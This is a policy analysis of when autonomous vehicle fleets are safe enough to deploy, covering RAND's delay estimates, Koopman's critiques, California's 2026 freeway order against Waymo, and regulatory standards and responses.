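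*The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the best-known estimate of how many lives would be lost by delaying driverless cars. It compares allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes the 500 scenarios they ran, which varied when the cars arrived, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported that the early policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all scenarios. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

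The early policy does well because the cars start saving lives at once and improve faster on the road. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, puts American road deaths in 2015 at 35,200. Suppose that number stays the same each year and driverless cars do a fifth of all driving. They start out 10% safer than people and improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years. On average, they are 50% safer and prevent 35,200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3,520 deaths a year. Waiting ten years for the finished version would therefore lead to 35,200 more deaths.

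The early policy can also lead to more deaths than the cautious one. Suppose that after five years one disastrous night leads governments to ban the cars. By then the cars have been 30% safer on average and have prevented about 10,600 deaths. Finished cars would prevent about 6,300 a year. If the ban delays finished cars by more than 20 months past the date when the cautious policy would have introduced them, the delay leads to more deaths than the early policy prevented.

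RAND's result is now mainly of historical interest for Waymo, because the fleet's 82% reduction in injury crashes already falls between RAND's two stricter thresholds, although RAND counted deaths. Kalra and Groves compared deploying the cars with waiting. They did not consider deploying them everywhere except on freeways, so their result is no argument against closing one kind of road to the cars.

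### Koopman's objections

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that being safer than a human driver overall is necessary but not enough. They say an acceptably safe fleet must also avoid moving risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow the industry's safety standards, satisfy regulators on particular risks and deal with questions of fairness. It must meet all of these criteria, so a very good score on one can't make up for failing another.

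A fleet's measured safety advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. Koopman (2024), in slides for a talk, notes that deaths per mile vary 3.4-fold between American states, and that the average car is about 12 years old and lacks newer safety features. A fleet of new cars may therefore be safer partly because its cars are newer. This matters for judging the software, but less for judging how safety in a city changes when new driverless taxis replace old cars.

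Risk can move from one group to another while the total falls. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year. Driverless cars would kill 30 people in cars and 25 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 45%, but five more pedestrians would die each year. Koopman's rule is that a fleet should not increase any group's risk.

Waymo's data show no such transfer of risk to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, who all have far fewer injury crashes with its cars than the human benchmark predicts. But Waymo does not publish separate figures for road workers or for children getting off school buses, the people most exposed to two of its repeated failures.

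In a negligence case, a court asks whether a driver owed someone a duty of care and whether breaking that duty caused the harm. Koopman argues that if a human driver would have been negligent in the same situation, the fleet's statistics are irrelevant. A taxi driver who hits a child after passing a stopped school bus can't defend himself by pointing to thirty years without a crash.

Koopman's essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* extends this to failures that happen to hurt nobody, such as blocking a fire engine or driving against traffic. He wants companies to deal with "risk hot-spots" instead of relying on a statistical total. He also objects that an average can't include a rare event that hasn't happened yet, such as the 500-crash event in the earlier example of two fleets.

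### How each side can answer the other

A defender of the average can reply that people move between conditions. A road worker also drives home and crosses streets. Suppose, with invented figures, that traffic kills 40 in every million road workers a year at work and 110 in every million elsewhere. If a fleet doubled the first risk and halved the second, a worker's total risk would fall from 150 to 80 + 55 = 135 in a million, even though the worker would be in more danger at work.

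This is a good reply to the claim that road workers lose out. But if the fleet avoided roadworks and kept its benefits elsewhere, the worker's risk would be 40 + 55 = 95. A lower total risk doesn't justify an extra danger that the operator could cheaply prevent.

The defender can point out that courts in negligence cases decide who pays after a crash, not whether a driver may continue to drive. A careful driver who runs one red light is liable for the damage and usually keeps the licence. That seems right for a single mistake, but it works less well for a driver who enters closed roadworks, gets a warning, promises to improve and does it again. The equivalent for a fleet is a failure that recurs after a repair.

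Plain mistakes can also lead to deaths indirectly. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman points out that Cruise had to shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though the company had used its data to claim a large safety advantage. The shutdown deprived its passengers of whatever safety benefit the cars provided. Someone who cares only about total harm therefore has a reason to care about failures that destroy public trust.

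The objection about unknown events is harder to apply fairly. A regulator that demanded proof that a disaster will never happen could never approve anything, because no operator can prove that. But an operator can show how its fleet behaves in an earthquake drill. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Koopman asked Waymo for such a drill, with city officials invited to take part.

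Most of the disagreement disappears when the operator can keep its cars out of the conditions where they fail. The disagreement remains when the operator can't separate the failure from the rest of the service, for example because it could happen on any residential street. In that case, the decision should probably rest on the average, provided the people exposed to the failure are also safer overall.

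### Stricter permits for larger fleets

A thousand driverless cars stopped in a power cut can block a city's fire engines, while ten are only a nuisance. After the San Francisco power cut, Cummings and Koopman both said that operators should have to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The operator would have to show that it can handle a large-scale failure. Cummings rejected the idea that the power cut was unusual, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time".

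California's list of changes that require a new application has no fleet-size threshold. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must apply again before it uses a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model or different hours, but not before it grows from 100 cars to 1,000 in the same area. The department can reduce a fleet's size, but only as an enforcement measure after it finds a problem.

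The earlier formula for how long a car stands still in a queue for remote assistance suggests how to set a limit. Setting that time to zero gives the largest fleet the staff can keep up with:

*N* = *sT*/*h*

With 20 assistants (*s*), 20 minutes of driving between requests (*T*) and one minute per answer (*h*), the limit is 400 cars. If harder questions take two minutes each, it falls to 200. An operator could raise the limit by hiring more assistants or improving the software so that the cars ask less often, and could prove the higher limit in a drill.

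If driverless cars prevent crashes, a cap of this kind would lead to more crashes by putting some passengers back with human drivers. A fixed number would also penalise a well-prepared operator as much as a badly prepared one, so a cap based on demonstrated capacity seems better. Even that would not account for failures shared by several companies, such as the loss of a mobile network that all their cars use.

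Since July 2026, California has required operators of driverless cars to certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Operators must also order their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's electronic message. But a car stuck in a jam can't leave, so a drill should measure how long it takes for the last car to get out.

### Approving each operating domain separately

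Under the third position, a fleet's average has to be good within each operating domain that the regulator approves. A good record on city streets qualifies a fleet to operate there but not on freeways, and a failure on freeways doesn't automatically end its city service.

California's permits already work partly in this way. Before adding a type of road, a company has to submit an updated safety case and test its cars for at least 25,000 miles throughout the intended domain. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without an injury crash would rule out only rates above 120 per million miles, about 32 times Waymo's human benchmark for city streets. Nearly all of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case.

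It is hard to decide how finely to divide the domain. If a regulator divides it into thousands of small conditions, every fleet will look worse than human drivers in some of them by chance. If it treats a whole state as one domain, a good average can hide conditions in which the fleet does badly. A boundary is useful if the car can reliably stay within it. A car can always tell whether it is about to join a freeway, because freeways are in fixed places. It may not be able to tell that a lane is closed, which was the original problem, so a restriction on closed lanes alone would have depended on an ability the cars lacked.

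### California's freeway order

The California Department of Motor Vehicles issued its order against Waymo on 11 November 2026 and announced it six days later. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order restricts both of Waymo's driverless permits, for commercial service and for testing. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department cited the entries on Route 101 on 5 November and another incident the next day.

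In that second incident, highway patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, slowing all the traffic behind them, when a Waymo car tried to pass them. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* adds that the car briefly used the emergency lane before the officers blocked that too.

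Nobody reported an injury in either incident. The department based its finding on repeated entries into places where construction workers and equipment were present. It also told KQED that these incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

California's rules let the department restrict a permit at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", even if no one has been hurt. Unless it finds such a hazard or has another listed ground for immediate action, it must give 30 days' notice. The company has five days to request a hearing, and the department must provide one within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. To get the restriction lifted, the company must satisfy the department that it has dealt with the cause. CBS News reports that Waymo will have to show its cars can detect and respond to construction zones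 and emergency vehicles.

The department could probably have gone further. Its rules also allow it to immediately suspend any car under an open federal recall of its driving system. Waymo's unfinished recall over closed freeway lanes covers its whole fleet, so the rule appears to let California take every Waymo car off the road. The state has let the cars keep driving on city streets, where the evidence that the fleet is safe is strong.

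Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but it also suspended freeway service in its other markets, where California has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The incidents are rare compared with Waymo's half a million weekly trips, but they are not isolated, since three cars entered the same closure on one night and the failure had already led to a recall in June.

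A rough calculation shows how many serious crashes the order must prevent to outweigh those it adds. Suppose a tenth of the fleet's four million weekly miles are on freeways, and human drivers have half as many serious crashes per mile there as on city streets, or about 0.105 per million miles. People driving those 400,000 miles would have about 0.04 serious crashes a week. Even if Waymo's cars would have had no serious crashes on freeways except in closed lanes, keeping them off all freeways would add only about one serious crash every 24 weeks, before subtracting the closed-lane crashes it prevents.

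Waymo's cars entered closed lanes 11 times in the 40 days to 9 November. At that rate, driving on freeways would do more harm than good if more than about one entry in 46 led to a serious crash. None of the 24 known entries did, but that would rule out only rates above about one in eight, even if the entries had been independent. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the entries are dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit. Under the order, some passengers will also travel on city streets instead, which may be riskier than the freeway. The order still looks reasonable while Waymo has no working repair, because it gives up little benefit by this estimate and a car that hits workers on foot at freeway speed could kill several people at once.

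### What official standards require

Regulators and standards bodies use three main definitions of "safe enough".

| Standard | Requirement | Can a good average satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human driving causes | Yes, unless the comparison is made separately for each condition |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No remaining risk that society would judge unacceptable | Not by itself, because one serious defect can be unreasonable |
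| Careful and competent driver | Safety at least equal to that of a good human driver | Partly, depending on whether the regulator judges the total or each situation |

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the first standard in 2017, holding that authorities should license the systems only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen keep this requirement but apply it to "comparable conditions", which brings their version close to the third position.

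The phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. California uses similar wording for its permits, and American law on vehicle defects also refers to unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, considers this criterion too weak, because in practice it means that a car is not dangerous enough to recall. He compares it to choosing food because it isn't poisonous, when it may still be inedible. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the industry's standards concentrate on hazards engineers have identified in advance and assume a human supervises the car. But requiring the absence of unreasonable risk can also be stricter than requiring a good average. Waymo had to recall its whole fleet over a problem with closed lanes, regardless of how few crashes it had elsewhere.

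Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The comparison with careful drivers leaves out drunk and reckless ones, so it is harder to pass than a comparison with all drivers. Waymo might still pass it on injury crashes. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as Waymo's benchmark, or about 1.9 per million miles, the fleet's rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower. But a careful driver would not follow a gap between cones into roadworks, so Waymo might fail if the regulator judged each situation separately. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

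A United Nations working group approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the UN forum on vehicle rules for a vote planned for June. The draft relies on a safety case and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety rather than on a required crash rate. It would not bind Waymo in the United States, because the US is not a party to the agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. An assessor elsewhere needs to check whether the national authority applies the regulation.

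The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and in 2025 it announced plans to revise equipment rules that assume a car has a human driver. The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would establish federal safety standards and strengthen NHTSA's authority, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. For now, state permits are the main way to approve one operating domain and refuse another, and some states use them much less than California does.

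### Choosing a response

An assessor should start with the mildest response that removes the danger, because every restriction also gives up some of the fleet's benefit. Waymo's two recalls of 19 November needed different responses. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company finished its update for handling officers who direct traffic on 6 November, so the cars can reasonably keep driving while someone checks that repair. Waymo had not finished a repair for the closed-lane failure, so a restriction was the better response.

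Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when the failure can occur anywhere in the service area and no narrower restriction would prevent it. It also makes sense when an operator has misled the regulator about safety, and California allows immediate suspension for this. The fleet's average and the evidence that a repair works both depend on the operator's data, so neither can be relied on much once those data are unreliable.

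If none of the circumstances below applies, correlated failure is no reason to reject the safety-on-average argument, and the fleet should continue.

| Circumstance | How to recognise it | First response | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few independent events behind the average | After allowing for clusters, the interval for the fleet's rate still includes the human rate | Continue, but cap the fleet at its present size | Restrict it to places with better evidence |
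| A plausible mix beyond the break-even share | The fleet is worse than human drivers in a condition that could dominate a bad day or a new city | Restrict service whenever that condition is likely | Close the areas or seasons where it is common |
| Harm that grows faster than the count | Cars stopped together could block every route or overwhelm remote assistance | Cap the fleet at the size it has handled in a drill | Stop service in the area before a forecast emergency |
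| Risk moved onto a group | Injuries or near misses rise for one group while the total falls | Restrict driving where that group is exposed | Stop if the cars can't avoid the group and its members are less safe overall |
| A fix that fails | The failure recurs after the update, and the rate per encounter is still too high | Restrict the condition until enough new encounters show that it is fixed | Stop if no restriction keeps the cars out of it |
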